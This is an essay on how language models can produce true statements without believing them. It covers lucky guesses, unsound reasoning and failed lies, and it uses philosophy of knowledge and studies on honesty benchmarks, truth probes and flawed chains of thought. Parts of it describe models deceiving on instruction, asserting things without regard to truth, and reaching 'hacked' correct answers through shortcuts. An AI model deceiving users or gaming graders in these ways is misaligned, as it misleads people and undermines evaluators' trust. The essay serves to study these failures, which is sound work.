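# Accidental Truths and Failed Lies in Language Model Outputs

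## How can a model say something true without believing it?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Some of its statements are true for reasons that have little to do with what it believes. The model may have guessed, made reasoning errors that cancel out, or tried to mislead someone while being wrong about the facts. Such a statement is an accidental truth, meaning that its truth is not explained by the speaker believing it on good grounds. The idea is older than language models, and philosophers who write about lying usually illustrate it with a piece of fiction.

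Jean-Paul Sartre's short story *The Wall* (1937) is set during the Spanish Civil War. The Fascists have condemned the narrator, Pablo Ibbieta, to death, and officers offer to spare him if he gives up his comrade Ramon Gris. Ibbieta believes that Gris is hiding with cousins four kilometres from the city, but he says that he doesn't know where Gris is and thought he was in Madrid. After the officers give him time to reconsider, he tells them that Gris is in the cemetery, in a vault or in the gravediggers' shack, because he wants to watch them search the graves for nothing. Without Ibbieta's knowledge, Gris had quarrelled with his cousins and gone to hide in the cemetery. The soldiers find him in the gravediggers' shack, and the officers spare Ibbieta.

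Retellings of Sartre's story tend to simplify it. Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, describe two lies, a false one about Madrid that protects Gris and a true one about the cemetery that dooms him, and they acknowledge in a footnote that they have stylised the plot. In Sartre's text, Ibbieta says only that he *thought* Gris was in Madrid, which is a false report of his own belief rather than an assertion about where Gris is. Only the cemetery remark turns out to be true, because Ibbieta's belief about where Gris was hiding, correct until the Tuesday, was out of date.

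### Statement, belief and fact

The statement (S) is what the speaker asserts, the belief (B) is what the speaker thinks is true, and the fact (T) is what is true. For Ibbieta, S and T are both the cemetery, while B is the cousins' house. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses the same letters in a test designed to distinguish lying from ignorance in language models.

Each pair of letters gives one property. Truthfulness is agreement of the statement with the facts (S with T). Honesty is agreement of the statement with the speaker's own belief (S with B). Accuracy is agreement of the belief with the facts (B with T). *Truthful AI* (2021), a paper proposing standards for what AI systems assert, expresses the same relations as logical implications about a whole system:

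- truthful: for every S, if the system states S, then S is true;
- honest: for every S, if the system states S, then it believes S;
- "undeluded", the paper's word for accurate: for every S, if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is both honest and accurate is also truthful, because it states only what it believes and believes only what is true. But a system that states only truths can still be dishonest, inaccurate or both, and accidental truths arise in such cases.

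"Truthful" means different things in philosophy and AI research. James Edwin Mahon, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), calls a statement truthful when the speaker believes it, so Ibbieta's remark is true but "untruthful". In the AI literature, the same remark is truthful because it is true, but dishonest because Ibbieta didn't believe it.

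A statement can be honest or dishonest, and true or false, which gives four combinations. The labels below come from Icard and colleagues. The example comes from *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), which describes a football referee who relies on linesmen to tell him whether a player is offside.

| | True (S = T) | False (S ≠ T) |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest (S = B)** | "Objective truth": the linesmen report offside correctly and the referee passes it on | "Erroneous truth": the linesmen are mistaken and the referee passes it on in good faith |
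| **Dishonest (S ≠ B)** | "Erroneous lie": Ibbieta names the cemetery and Gris is there | "Objective lie": Ibbieta names the cemetery and Gris is still with his cousins |

Philosophers dispute whether the lower left cell, where a speaker says something true but believes it is false, should count as lying. Either way, the speaker's belief must be wrong. On a yes-or-no question, a mistaken speaker who asserts the opposite of what they believe always says something true. When there are many possible hiding places, they also need luck to name the right one.

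Friedl and colleagues distinguish two ways of being wrong. Their first referee trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time and happens to get one of the bad calls, so nobody in his position could have done better. Their second referee has perfect linesmen but overrules a correct report because he wrongly believes that someone has bribed them. They prove, under some technical assumptions, that a sufficiently capable agent whose observations settle a question will answer it honestly exactly when it answers truthfully, so the lower left cell is empty for such an agent. Ibbieta's error was of the first kind, since he had no way of knowing from a cellar that Gris had moved.

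The table also leaves out intention. Icard and colleagues' formal model does not represent the intention to deceive, so they use the mismatch between belief and content as a stand-in. An actor who delivers a line he thinks is false, but which happens to be true, would therefore be placed in the same cell of the table as Ibbieta.

### Four kinds of accidental truth

That table assumes throughout that the speaker has a belief, and it doesn't record whether the speaker had good reasons for it. Both the assumption and the omission cause problems when the speaker is a language model, so the cases divide into four kinds. The examples below are invented to illustrate them.

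A lucky guess is a correct answer given without a settled belief or enough evidence. Ask a model in which year a small-town bridge opened, and it may answer 1911 on one run, 1908 on the next and 1913 on a third. If the bridge opened in 1911, the first answer is true. Current definitions of honesty disagree about how to classify it. Ren and colleagues put a model whose answers are inconsistent in a category of its own, "no belief", and do not count its statement as a lie. Friedl and colleagues instead define honesty by comparing probabilities. An answer *y* to a question about some quantity *Y* is honest if, for every alternative *ŷ*,

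Pr(*Y* = *y* | what the agent observes) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *ŷ* | what the agent observes),

where the probabilities are those of the agent's own model of the world. On this definition a guess is honest as long as no other year seems likelier, however unlikely the year itself may be. An agent that finds all the years equally probable is honest whichever one it names.

An unsound correct answer is a true answer reached by faulty reasoning. Many models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by striking out the two sixes and gets 1/4. The answer is right, but the same step would fail on almost any other fraction. This is a borderline case of saying something true without believing it, because the model may believe that 16/64 equals 1/4. It may even have settled on the answer independently of the steps it wrote. Its statement would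 then match both its belief and the fact, and only the written reasoning would be faulty.

An answer can also contradict the model's internal state. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier on these activations, called a truth probe, to tell whether the model represents a given statement as true. Suppose a model has learned a popular misconception from its training text, and a user asks it to play a scientist who rejects that misconception. If the model plays the part well, its output is true but the probe classifies it as false, even though neither the user nor the model need be deceiving anyone.

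A failed lie is a true statement that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to deceive. Suppose a company's chief executive resigned after the model's training data ended, and the deputy took over. An operator instructs the model to mislead callers about who runs the company, and the model names the deputy. Like Ibbieta, the model tries to deceive but tells the truth because its belief is outdated. A probe might well mark this answer as false too, so one output can belong to both of the last two kinds, but only the failed lie requires an intent to deceive.

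### What "belief" can mean for a language model

All of this depends on B, the model's belief, which is the hardest of the three letters to determine. *Truthful AI* proposes that a good procedure for ascribing beliefs to a system should yield beliefs that predict its behaviour in situations where it acts competently, and that correspond naturally to the computations that cause the behaviour. Researchers have mostly pursued these two criteria separately.

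Ren and colleagues define a model's belief by its behaviour, as the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, provided that its answers to related questions agree. A model that believes Paris is the capital of France should name Paris when asked for the capital, and should also direct a traveller to Paris if they ask how to get to the capital.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, put this sort of consistency to a demanding test. They gave each of nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, which player in a game of Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment came out. For every case they asked 16 different questions. Three asked how probable the event was, and thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to order the test or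 accept a bet at given odds. They then assumed that a single hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, lay behind all 16 responses to a case. Each decision *j* depends on it through

logit Pr(decision *j* is yes | *z*) = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* · logit(*z*), with β*ⱼ* > 0,

where logit(*p*) is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). In words, a stronger belief always makes a "yes" more likely, and each question has its own threshold and its own amount of noise. If a model has nothing like a belief, a value of *z* inferred from some of its responses should be of little use in predicting the others.

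For the most capable models, predictions ranked pairs of held-out responses correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Weaker models did much worse, and their decisions shifted when the researchers reworded the same choice as a bet. Asking the best models for a probability alone captured over 90% of the predictive power of the full set of questions. These results support the working notion of belief, at least for strong models facing one-off decisions with two possible outcomes.

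Smolin and Wilder also had two models reason about a case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which line of reasoning the model had written. A model's belief may therefore depend partly on the run, and an answer that differs from what the model usually says may still match what it believed in that run.

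The internal approach locates belief in the model's activations. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models take on 15 historical personas. They used truth probes to score claims that people of the time accepted but that are now known to be false, such as that a light-carrying aether exists. Further training on 300 in-character examples per persona made Llama 3.3 70B identify itself as the character 98% of the time, but it moved the era's false beliefs only 0.05 towards "true", on a scale where 0 was the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. Because the claims were all false, the experiment shows that what a model says (S) can differ from what it believes (B), but not that this can lead it to say something true.

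Behavioural tests and activation probes can give different results on whether a model believes a claim. A more thorough form of character training led the same Llama model to defend the era's false claims 62% of the time when challenged, with a shift of 0.12 on the probe scale. Emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material makes a model misbehave broadly, produced a lower defence rate (56%) but a larger probe shift (0.28) for the falsehoods it affected most. The two sets of claims differed, so the comparison is rough, but it is enough to show that the answer can depend on the measure. Sturgeon and colleagues use the word "believe" only as shorthand, and they warn that their probes may be tracking how coherent or likely a statement is.

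Sceptics deny that a model has any beliefs to measure. Murray Shanahan and his co-authors, as summarised by Sturgeon and colleagues, hold that a dialogue system is better described as role-playing than as having mental states. Others object that models are incoherent, because they make contradictory choices when a problem is reframed and output probabilities that break the rules of probability. Smolin and Wilder answer that people do all of this too, so incoherence alone cannot settle the matter. But they concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still refuse to call *z* a belief. That disagreement seems to me hard to settle by experiment, because it is about what the word "belief" requires.

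Much of the classification still applies if, as the sceptic holds, models have no beliefs. Truthfulness can still be judged by comparing a model's statements with the facts. A reader can identify a correct answer with unsound reasoning by checking whether the written steps support the written conclusion. A lucky guess can be described as one right answer among the different answers a model gives on different runs. A clash between a model's output and its activations is still a disagreement between two measurements, although the sceptic will not accept that the model disbelieves what it states.

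The failed lie is the hardest case to define without belief, since its definition mentions both a belief and an aim. *Truthful AI* defines an AI "lie" without referring to belief, as a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards making it true. This excludes failed lies, because they are true. Dropping the requirement of falsity would let in a statement that was chosen for its effect and happens to be true, but that describes indifference to the truth, whereas Ibbieta was trying to avoid saying what was true. Had he thought that Gris was in the cemetery, he would have named somewhere else. A sceptic could look for the same pattern in a model without using the word "belief", by adding to its input that the deputy now runs the company and checking whether it then gives callers a different name.

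## When is a correct answer only a lucky guess?

If a model is asked three times when a small-town bridge opened and gives a different year each time, few people would say it knew the date, even if one of the years is right. Philosophers have spent more than sixty years trying to say what a lucky correct answer lacks. Their proposals suggest different ways to test whether a model's correct answer was lucky.

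### Why a lucky true belief is not knowledge

On one traditional definition, a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) gives two counterexamples. In one, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith will get the job and, unknown to him, he also has ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion is true and he has strong evidence for it, but he doesn't know it, because the coins that make it true are his own, and he has never counted them.

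Gettier's other case includes an actual guess. Smith has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford and no idea where his friend Brown is. He picks Barcelona at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones turns out to be driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona.

If Smith stated either conclusion, he would be honest and correct. His statement, his belief and the fact would all agree, so comparing them would not show that he was right by luck.

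Pritchard (2015), in *Anti-luck epistemology and the Gettier problem*, starts from a general account of luck, on which an event is lucky if it happens but would not have happened in many situations very similar to the actual one. Low probability alone does not make an event lucky. Losing a lottery is very likely, yet the loser could easily have won, since only a few balls had to fall differently. Pritchard compares this with a bet, at equally long odds, that he will win the Olympic 100 metres. Losing that bet involves no luck, because a great deal would have to change for him to win.

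A true belief is lucky, on this account, if the same basis could easily have led to a false one. In Pritchard's example, a farmer mistakes a hairy dog for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, hidden behind the dog. If the sheep had wandered off, the farmer would have believed the same thing and been wrong. The requirement that a belief could not easily have been false is called safety. *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, names Timothy Williamson and Ernest Sosa as the other main defenders of this requirement.

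Safety is harder to apply in mathematics. A true mathematical statement could not have been false, so even a belief formed by tossing a coin seems to pass. Pritchard replies that the method matters, because the same coin could easily have led to a false belief about some other statement. *Pritchard's Epistemology and Necessary Truths* (2024) disputes that this reply solves the problem. If a model guesses "yes" when asked whether a large number is prime, Pritchard's version at least suggests testing it on many other numbers of the same size.

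Safety is not enough for knowledge either, as Pritchard shows with a helpful demon who changes the facts to fit whatever a person believes. That person's beliefs could hardly be false, but the person's abilities play no part in making them true. Sosa's theory centres on ability. Greco explains it with an archer in his review of Sosa's book *Epistemic Explanations*. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits the target because of the skill. Suppose a gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and another gust blows it back. The shot is accurate and adroit but not apt. Sosa holds that knowledge is apt, a success that comes from competence.

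Sosa also distinguishes guessing from judging. In the interview *The Virtue Epistemologists* (Marshall, 2016), he says that a quiz-show contestant who guesses is trying to give the right answer, while a person who judges is trying to get it right through competence. When the risk of error is too high, giving no answer is the better performance. Sosa quotes Descartes, who held that someone who affirms what they do not clearly perceive is at fault even if they reach the truth by chance.

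To apply Pritchard's theory, a tester asks what the model would have said under slightly different conditions, which an experiment can often settle. In Sosa's theory, whether the answer was a lucky guess depends on what produced it, and researchers can observe much less of that.

### Definitions of knowledge for language models

*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) rewrites five philosophical definitions of knowledge as conditions on a language model. The definitions are based on work by Crispin Sartwell, Robert Nozick, Timothy Williamson, Linda Zagzebski and J. L. Austin, in the order of the rows below, and they differ in how they treat a lucky guess.

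| What knowledge is | When a model knows a statement *p* | How a lucky guess fares |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent true belief | *p* is true, and the model is confident of *p* and of everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it | Fails, because a guess has no related beliefs around it |
| Justified true belief | *p* is true, the model is confident of it, and some rationale for it is available | Fails, because a guess has no justification |
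| A basic state that cannot be analysed further | *p* is in the model's "knowledge bank" | Passes, if the bank is simply whatever the model outputs |
| Belief from intellectual virtue | *p* is true, and the model believes it only because it aims at the truth | Fails, because the model reached the truth by accident |
| Belief that supports correct predictions | *p* and its relevant consequences are probably both believed and true | Usually fails, because the model will get related questions wrong |

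Fierro and colleagues tried some of these tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, using the statement that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that the statement is true and that platypuses have fur. But it also answered that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals, so it fails the test of coherent belief. It passes the test of justified belief because its step-by-step explanation was sound, and the test of prediction because the rule "mammals do not lay eggs" is nearly always reliable.

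But it would be odd to call the platypus answer lucky. The model gave relevant reasons for it, and its mistake was to overgeneralise about mammals. Incoherence can therefore disqualify an answer that nobody would call a guess. The justification test can make the opposite mistake and accept a lucky answer, since Smith could have given an excellent rationale for his belief about the coins. None of the five conditions directly requires that the model could not easily have been wrong.

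Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. The virtue definition was the most popular among philosophers, 62% of whom agreed with it, as did 57% of computer scientists. It is also one of the hardest to test. Fierro and colleagues suggest looking inside a model for separate mechanisms of recall and guessing. They note that Eden Biran and others took a simpler precaution in 2024. Biran's group removed critical parts of the input and excluded facts that the model still predicted correctly, reasoning that it must have guessed them.

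### The correction for guessing

Examiners have long estimated how many of the right answers on a whole test were luck. If a test has 100 questions with four options each, and a model knows 60 of the answers and guesses at random on the other 40, it will get about 10 of those guesses right and 30 wrong. Its score will be about 70, and about one in seven of its right answers will be luck.

The examiner sees only 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones. But with four options, random guessing produces three misses for every hit, so a third of the wrong answers estimates the number of lucky ones. Subtracting them gives 70 − 30/3 = 60, which is the number the model knew. For *R* right answers, *W* wrong answers and *k* options, the estimate is

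*R* − *W*/(*k* − 1).

The estimate is exact only on average. 40 such guesses will typically produce between about 7 and 13 lucky hits. With 13 hits, the model would have 73 right and 27 wrong, and the formula would give an estimate of 64 known answers.

According to Roberts, in *Let's Talk About the "Correction for Guessing" Formula*, the formula assumes that test-takers either know the answer to a question or don't, that they guess when they don't, and that every wrong answer comes from a random guess. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called the idea that people either know or guess at random "usually totally implausible". NCME's *Formula Scoring of Multiple choice Tests* (1988), a teaching module for educational testers, describes even the name "correction for guessing" as a misnomer, because the corrected scores don't approximate what people would have scored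 without guessing.

Two changes to the example show how large the formula's errors can be. Suppose the model can rule out two options on each of the 40 questions it doesn't know. It will get about 20 of them right, for a score of 80, and the formula will give 80 − 20/3, or about 73, which overstates its knowledge by 13 questions. Now suppose the model holds a popular misconception on each of the 40 and picks the wrong option every time. The formula gives 60 − 40/3, or about 47, although the model knows 60 answers and has guessed none.

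Both departures are likely in language models. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) warns that accidental patterns in how people write the options can let a model pick the right one without knowing the answer. Researchers can look for such patterns by testing whether a model beats chance when it sees the options without the question. The problem predates AI, and *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions*, a review of work on human test-takers, listed partial knowledge, the elimination of options and habits of choosing certain positions among the factors that weaken the formula.

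*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) proposes measuring the effect of elimination instead of assuming it away. The method groups several questions and puts all their options into one pool. With five four-option questions, the model has to match each question to one of 20 options, using no option twice. Random guessing gets all five ordinary questions right with probability 1/4⁵, or about one in a thousand. With the pool the probability is

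(20 − 5)!/20! ≈ 0.00000054,

or about one in two million. A model that recognises the right answers should lose nothing, as long as no other option in the pool also answers the question. A model that had picked the least implausible of four options may now prefer an answer written for a different question. The paper calls the resulting drop in accuracy the "elimination credit". Some of the drop could have another cause, though, since a longer list may also distract a model that does know the answer.

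An examiner can't use either method to identify which of the 70 right answers were lucky, because the formula works with totals and pooling estimates an average over the questions.

### An experiment that identifies individual lucky answers

Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, designed a test that shows in each case whether a correct answer was lucky. He gave Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba, small tables of five candidates and asked whether exactly one of them met certain conditions. In one recorded case, a candidate needed a YES in three fields. Lucas had all three. Emma had two, and a label marked her third field as not supplied. The prompt stated that this meant unknown, not false, and let the model look up the value with a single tool call. The model wrote in its reasoning that a YES for Emma would make two candidates qualify. It then excluded her because it couldn't confirm that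 she qualified, and named Lucas without looking up the value.

Bronder gave every prompt two hidden completions. If Emma's missing value is NO, the right answer is Lucas. If it is YES, no single candidate qualifies, and the right answer is that nothing has been established. The model sees the same text in both cases, so an answer given without checking is right under one completion and wrong under the other. This comes close to turning Pritchard's idea of luck into an experiment, because it changes only the fact and not the basis for the answer.

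A separate program identified the unsupported answers. It tried every possible value in the missing field and checked whether the correct answer changed. If it did, and the model had named a candidate without looking at the field, the program flagged the model's answer, whether or not it was right. The program didn't need the hidden value or access to the model's internal state.

In a test of 64 cases where the missing value mattered, the model gave 21 unsupported answers, of which 10 were wrong and 11 were right by accident. Someone who checked only the answers would have counted 54 of the 64 as correct, though about one in five of those were lucky guesses.

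The program then looked up the missing value in each of the 21 flagged cases and gave the model another turn. The model corrected all 10 wrong answers and kept the 11 lucky ones, which the evidence now supported. Correct answers rose from 54 to 64, and supported answers from 43 to 64. In 32 other cases, where the table already contained everything needed, the model's answers stayed correct, including 30 where Bronder deliberately supplied redundant evidence.

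That result left open whether the evidence had helped or only the chance to reconsider. Bronder addressed this with 512 new responses, two for each of 256 prompts, of which 33 contained an unsupported answer. He restored each of the 33 conversations to the point where the model had answered and continued it in three ways, with tool responses that differed by a single character:

| Response to the model | Result in the 33 cases |
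|---|---|
| The missing value counts against the answer | Withdrew the answer in 33 |
| The missing value supports the answer | Kept the answer in 33 |
| The lookup returns no value | Changed the answer in 0 |

Bronder rotated the characters' meanings between prompts, so the model could not have succeeded by withdrawing its answer whenever it saw a particular letter. Adding an extra turn that contained no information had no effect.

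Google's Gemma 4 31B looked up the missing value in all 512 of its first responses. Because it gave no unsupported answers, Bronder had none to repair, and the experiment did not test how Gemma would have responded to new evidence.

The results do not establish how often models guess. The share of unsupported answers from Qwen was 33% in the 64-case test but only about 6% in the larger one. Both kinds of task were artificial, and Bronder ran Gemma with sampling settings chosen for Qwen rather than the ones Google recommends. He tested only whether evidence makes a model withdraw a premature answer, not whether it makes an overcautious model commit to one. He worked alone as an independent researcher, relied heavily on AI systems to analyse the records and draft the paper, and had not publicly released the full archive when he wrote it. Still, the finding that unsupported answers split between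 right and wrong follows largely from the design, but the rates at which models give these answers and evidence repairs them need replication.

### Resampling and rewording

Bronder's method only works on tasks where the experimenter controls the missing fact. For an ordinary question, such as when a bridge opened, researchers can instead ask the model repeatedly and see whether the answer changes.

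The best-known version is semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar, Jannik Kossen, Lorenz Kuhn and Yarin Gal presented in *Nature* in 2024. They sampled several answers to a question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "1911" and "it opened in 1911" counted as one answer. In its simplest form, the measure is

*H* = −Σ *p*(*c*) log₂ *p*(*c*),

where *p*(*c*) is the share of the samples in group *c*. If ten samples give 1911 four times, 1908 three times and 1913 three times, the entropy is about 1.57 bits. If all ten agree, it is zero.

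Farquhar and his co-authors wanted to predict errors, so they judged the measure by how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. By that standard, a high score on a lucky guess counts as a false alarm, even though the score correctly indicates that the model doesn't know the answer.

*Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) proposes giving a model credit for a question only when it answers correctly over repeated trials with altered answer choices. A model guessing at random among five options has about a one in ten million chance of being right ten times out of ten, and about a 0.6% chance of being right at least six times. According to the paper, even a calculated success rate of 93% for the six-out-of-ten threshold does not guarantee that a model knows the answer.

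Those probabilities assume that each guess is independent of the last, but a model's guesses often are not. A model that favours option C, or that answers 1911 to every question about a bridge, will repeat the same guess indefinitely. Reordering the options or asking about other bridges exposes these preferences. Rewording the question also helps. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models changed their decisions when the same choice became a bet, which shows how much the wording can matter.

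In Bronder's data, the 33 unsupported answers came from 31 prompts. For 29 of those prompts, the model gave an unsupported answer on only one of its two runs, and in most of these cases it looked up the missing value on the other. A tester who compared the two runs would have seen the difference. For the remaining two prompts, both runs produced an unsupported answer, so agreement between them would not have shown that the model knew the answer.

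Treating a success rate as a measure of luck also faces a philosophical objection. Someone who believes, purely from the odds, that their lottery ticket has lost will almost always be right. Pritchard denies that they know it, because in his theory the ticket could easily have won even though a win was improbable. On his view, a model could give the right answer on 999 runs out of 1,000 and still be lucky, if it could easily have been wrong. *Lotteries, Possible Worlds, and Probability* (2022) argues that Pritchard's approach has no advantage over judging a belief by how probable the evidence makes it. If that is right, repeated sampling is closer to measuring what matters, although it still captures only the variation that the tester thought to introduce.

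### Indifference to the truth

A person who guesses on a quiz usually wants to be right, but the bullshitter in Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* (1986) chooses words for their effect and doesn't care whether they are true. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of what they think is true in order to lead others away from it, as Ibbieta did when he named the cemetery. Frankfurt's example of a bullshitter is a pompous Fourth of July speaker who praises the Founding Fathers. He isn't trying to deceive anyone about American history, but he wants the audience to think of him as a patriot. His speech would be bullshit even if everything in it were true.

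Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the idea to chatbots in *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024). They distinguish "soft" bullshit, which a speaker produces without concern for the truth, from "hard" bullshit, which is also meant to mislead people about what the speaker is doing. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, because its designers built it to generate convincing text rather than to report facts. On this view, its correct answers are bullshit as much as its errors are.

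That conclusion seems too broad. A system trained to predict text may become sensitive to the truth because true statements are often easier to predict, and developers also train models directly on whether their answers are correct. Bronder's Qwen model failed to look up values it needed, but it withdrew all 33 unsupported answers when the evidence contradicted them. A speaker with no regard for the truth would have no reason to do that. Hicks and his co-authors could reply that the model was only producing the most plausible continuation of text that now contained the evidence. The dispute is then about whether being reliably sensitive to evidence amounts to concern for the truth, or whether concern also requires a motive.

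Kaiqu Liang, Haimin Hu and colleagues tried to measure indifference without settling that question. Their *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares the probability a model assigns to a claim internally with whether the model asserts the claim. Their "Bullshit Index" is

1 − |*r*|,

where *r* is the correlation between the two across many claims. A model that asserts what it believes has a correlation near 1 and an index near 0. So does a consistent liar, whose correlation is near −1, because lying also depends on belief. The index approaches 1 when the model's assertions have no relation to its beliefs. Liang and colleagues found that it rose after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of training that rewards answers people rate highly.

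The index does not measure whether assertions are true, so true assertions do not lower it. But a low index does not rule out luck, because a model could sincerely report many beliefs it had picked up from an unreliable source, and some of them would be true by accident.

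## Can a correct answer rest on reasoning that does not support it?

Readers can check whether the steps in a model's chain of thought lead to its conclusion. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a chain of thought valid when its steps are correct by the rules of the subject and agree with one another and with the conclusion. Researchers often call a correct answer reached by unsound reasoning a false positive, because a grader who looks only at the answer will pass it.

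### How often the reasoning is flawed

*Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) examined solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B to 146 olympiad-style problems. Both are reasoning models trained by rewarding correct final answers. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience checked the steps, with three reviewing each solution in turn. The final answer was correct for 117 problems (80.1%), but the reasoning was sound for only 58 of those (49.6%).

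The share of correct answers with sound reasoning depended on where the problems came from. It was 28 of 52 on a preliminary round of the China Mathematical Olympiad, 30 of 52 on problems from an NVIDIA training collection, and 0 of 13 on International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

The zero is less surprising given the grading rule, which failed any solution with a logical gap, even if every statement in it was true. Olympiad problems often ask for all the solutions to an equation. Finding them can be much easier than proving that there are no others, so a model can get full marks for the answer without proving that it is complete.

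Results for 2026 models look better. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected solutions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions across many subjects. They left out multiple-choice questions to reduce guessing. Of the 237 solutions, 154 had a correct answer, and 24 of those (about 16%) contained a false step.

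That count is uncertain. Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions, two AI models debated all of them, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. The physicists and the AI models agreed only 79.3% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, and the lead author decided the label for 16 of the 24. The rule was also more lenient than Guo and colleagues' rule, because a missing proof did not count as an error.

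In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts rather than false steps. They counted a correct answer as "hacked" if the model replaced the derivation the problem was meant to test with a shortcut, such as a numerical search or a guess that it then checked. One model wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed" before proposing an answer. An automatic detector classed 8.2% to 44.1% of leading models' correct answers as hacked, depending on the model, and the rate for GPT-5.5 was 21.0%. In a separate comparison by difficulty, the rate was 2.2% on common problems, 28.3% on olympiad problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam.

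The true rates could be higher or lower than those Ren, Zhai and colleagues report. They describe their rates as lower bounds because the detector missed about 39% of the shortcuts that experts had confirmed, but their figures imply that it also flagged about one in six of the solutions that the experts had accepted.

A shortcut can also be sound. In one example from Ren, Zhai and colleagues, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It estimated that the primes were near 200,162, tested the odd numbers around there, and multiplied candidates until the product matched. The researchers count this as a hack because the model bypassed the number theory. The model may not have shown the skill that the examiner wanted to test, but the multiplication proves its answer because a number has only one factorisation into primes.

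At olympiad level, the gap between correct answers and sound reasoning may now be small for the best models. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a report on the mathematics evaluation platform MathArena, GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, where graders mark the proofs. But that contest has only six problems, and a model that can write a sound proof on request may still take shortcuts when a question asks only for a number.

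The share of correct answers with flawed reasoning has therefore probably fallen, from about half in the 2025 study to perhaps a sixth on hard physics in 2026. But none of the newer studies repeats the original test, and they differ in subject, difficulty and strictness, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

### Six types of false positive

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) classified the ways bad reasoning can reach a correct answer. Their examples came from a small Qwen model they had trained by rewarding correct final answers.

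| Type | What goes wrong | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | The model uses an operation without checking that it is allowed | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | An invalid method gives the right number, such as striking out the sixes in 16/64 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | The model checks a few cases and declares a general rule | 21 |
| Miracle steps | The correct expression appears without a derivation | 21 |
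| Unverified assumptions | The model assumes something unproven that happens to hold | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | The reasoning contains an error that does not affect the answer | 15 |

A model overgeneralises if it tries *n* = 1, 2 and 3 in *n*² + *n*, gets 2, 6 and 12, and concludes that *n*² + *n* is always even. The conclusion is correct, because *n*² + *n* equals *n*(*n* + 1) and one of two consecutive numbers is always even, but three cases don't establish it. The same check would wrongly suggest that *n*² + *n* + 41 is always prime, because it gives the primes 43, 47 and 53. The pattern continues up to *n* = 39 and fails at *n* = 40, where the value is 41².

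A model can also neglect a precondition and still reach the right answer by luck. Suppose it is asked for the largest *x* with *x*² = 2*x*. It might divide both sides by *x* and answer 2, which is correct, but the division is only valid if *x* is not zero, and the model never checked. The division loses the solution *x* = 0, so the same step would have led to a wrong answer if the question had asked how many solutions there are.

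A model can also reach the correct answer to a geometry problem by relying on an unverified assumption. Suppose the question asks for the largest possible area of a triangle with perimeter 12. The model assumes that the triangle is equilateral, with sides of 4, and calculates an area of 4√3, or about 6.9. The answer is correct because an equilateral triangle has the largest area for a given perimeter, but the model has given no reason to think so.

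One solution in the paper contains three of the types. The problem concerns two functions, $f$ and $g$, on the positive whole numbers. Writing a superscript $k$ for applying a function $k$ times, the model had to find all pairs that satisfy, whatever the value of $n$, the equation $g^{f(n)}(n) + f^{g(n)+1}(n) = 1 + f(n+1) - g(n+1)$. The only answer is $f(n) = n$ and $g(n) = 1$.

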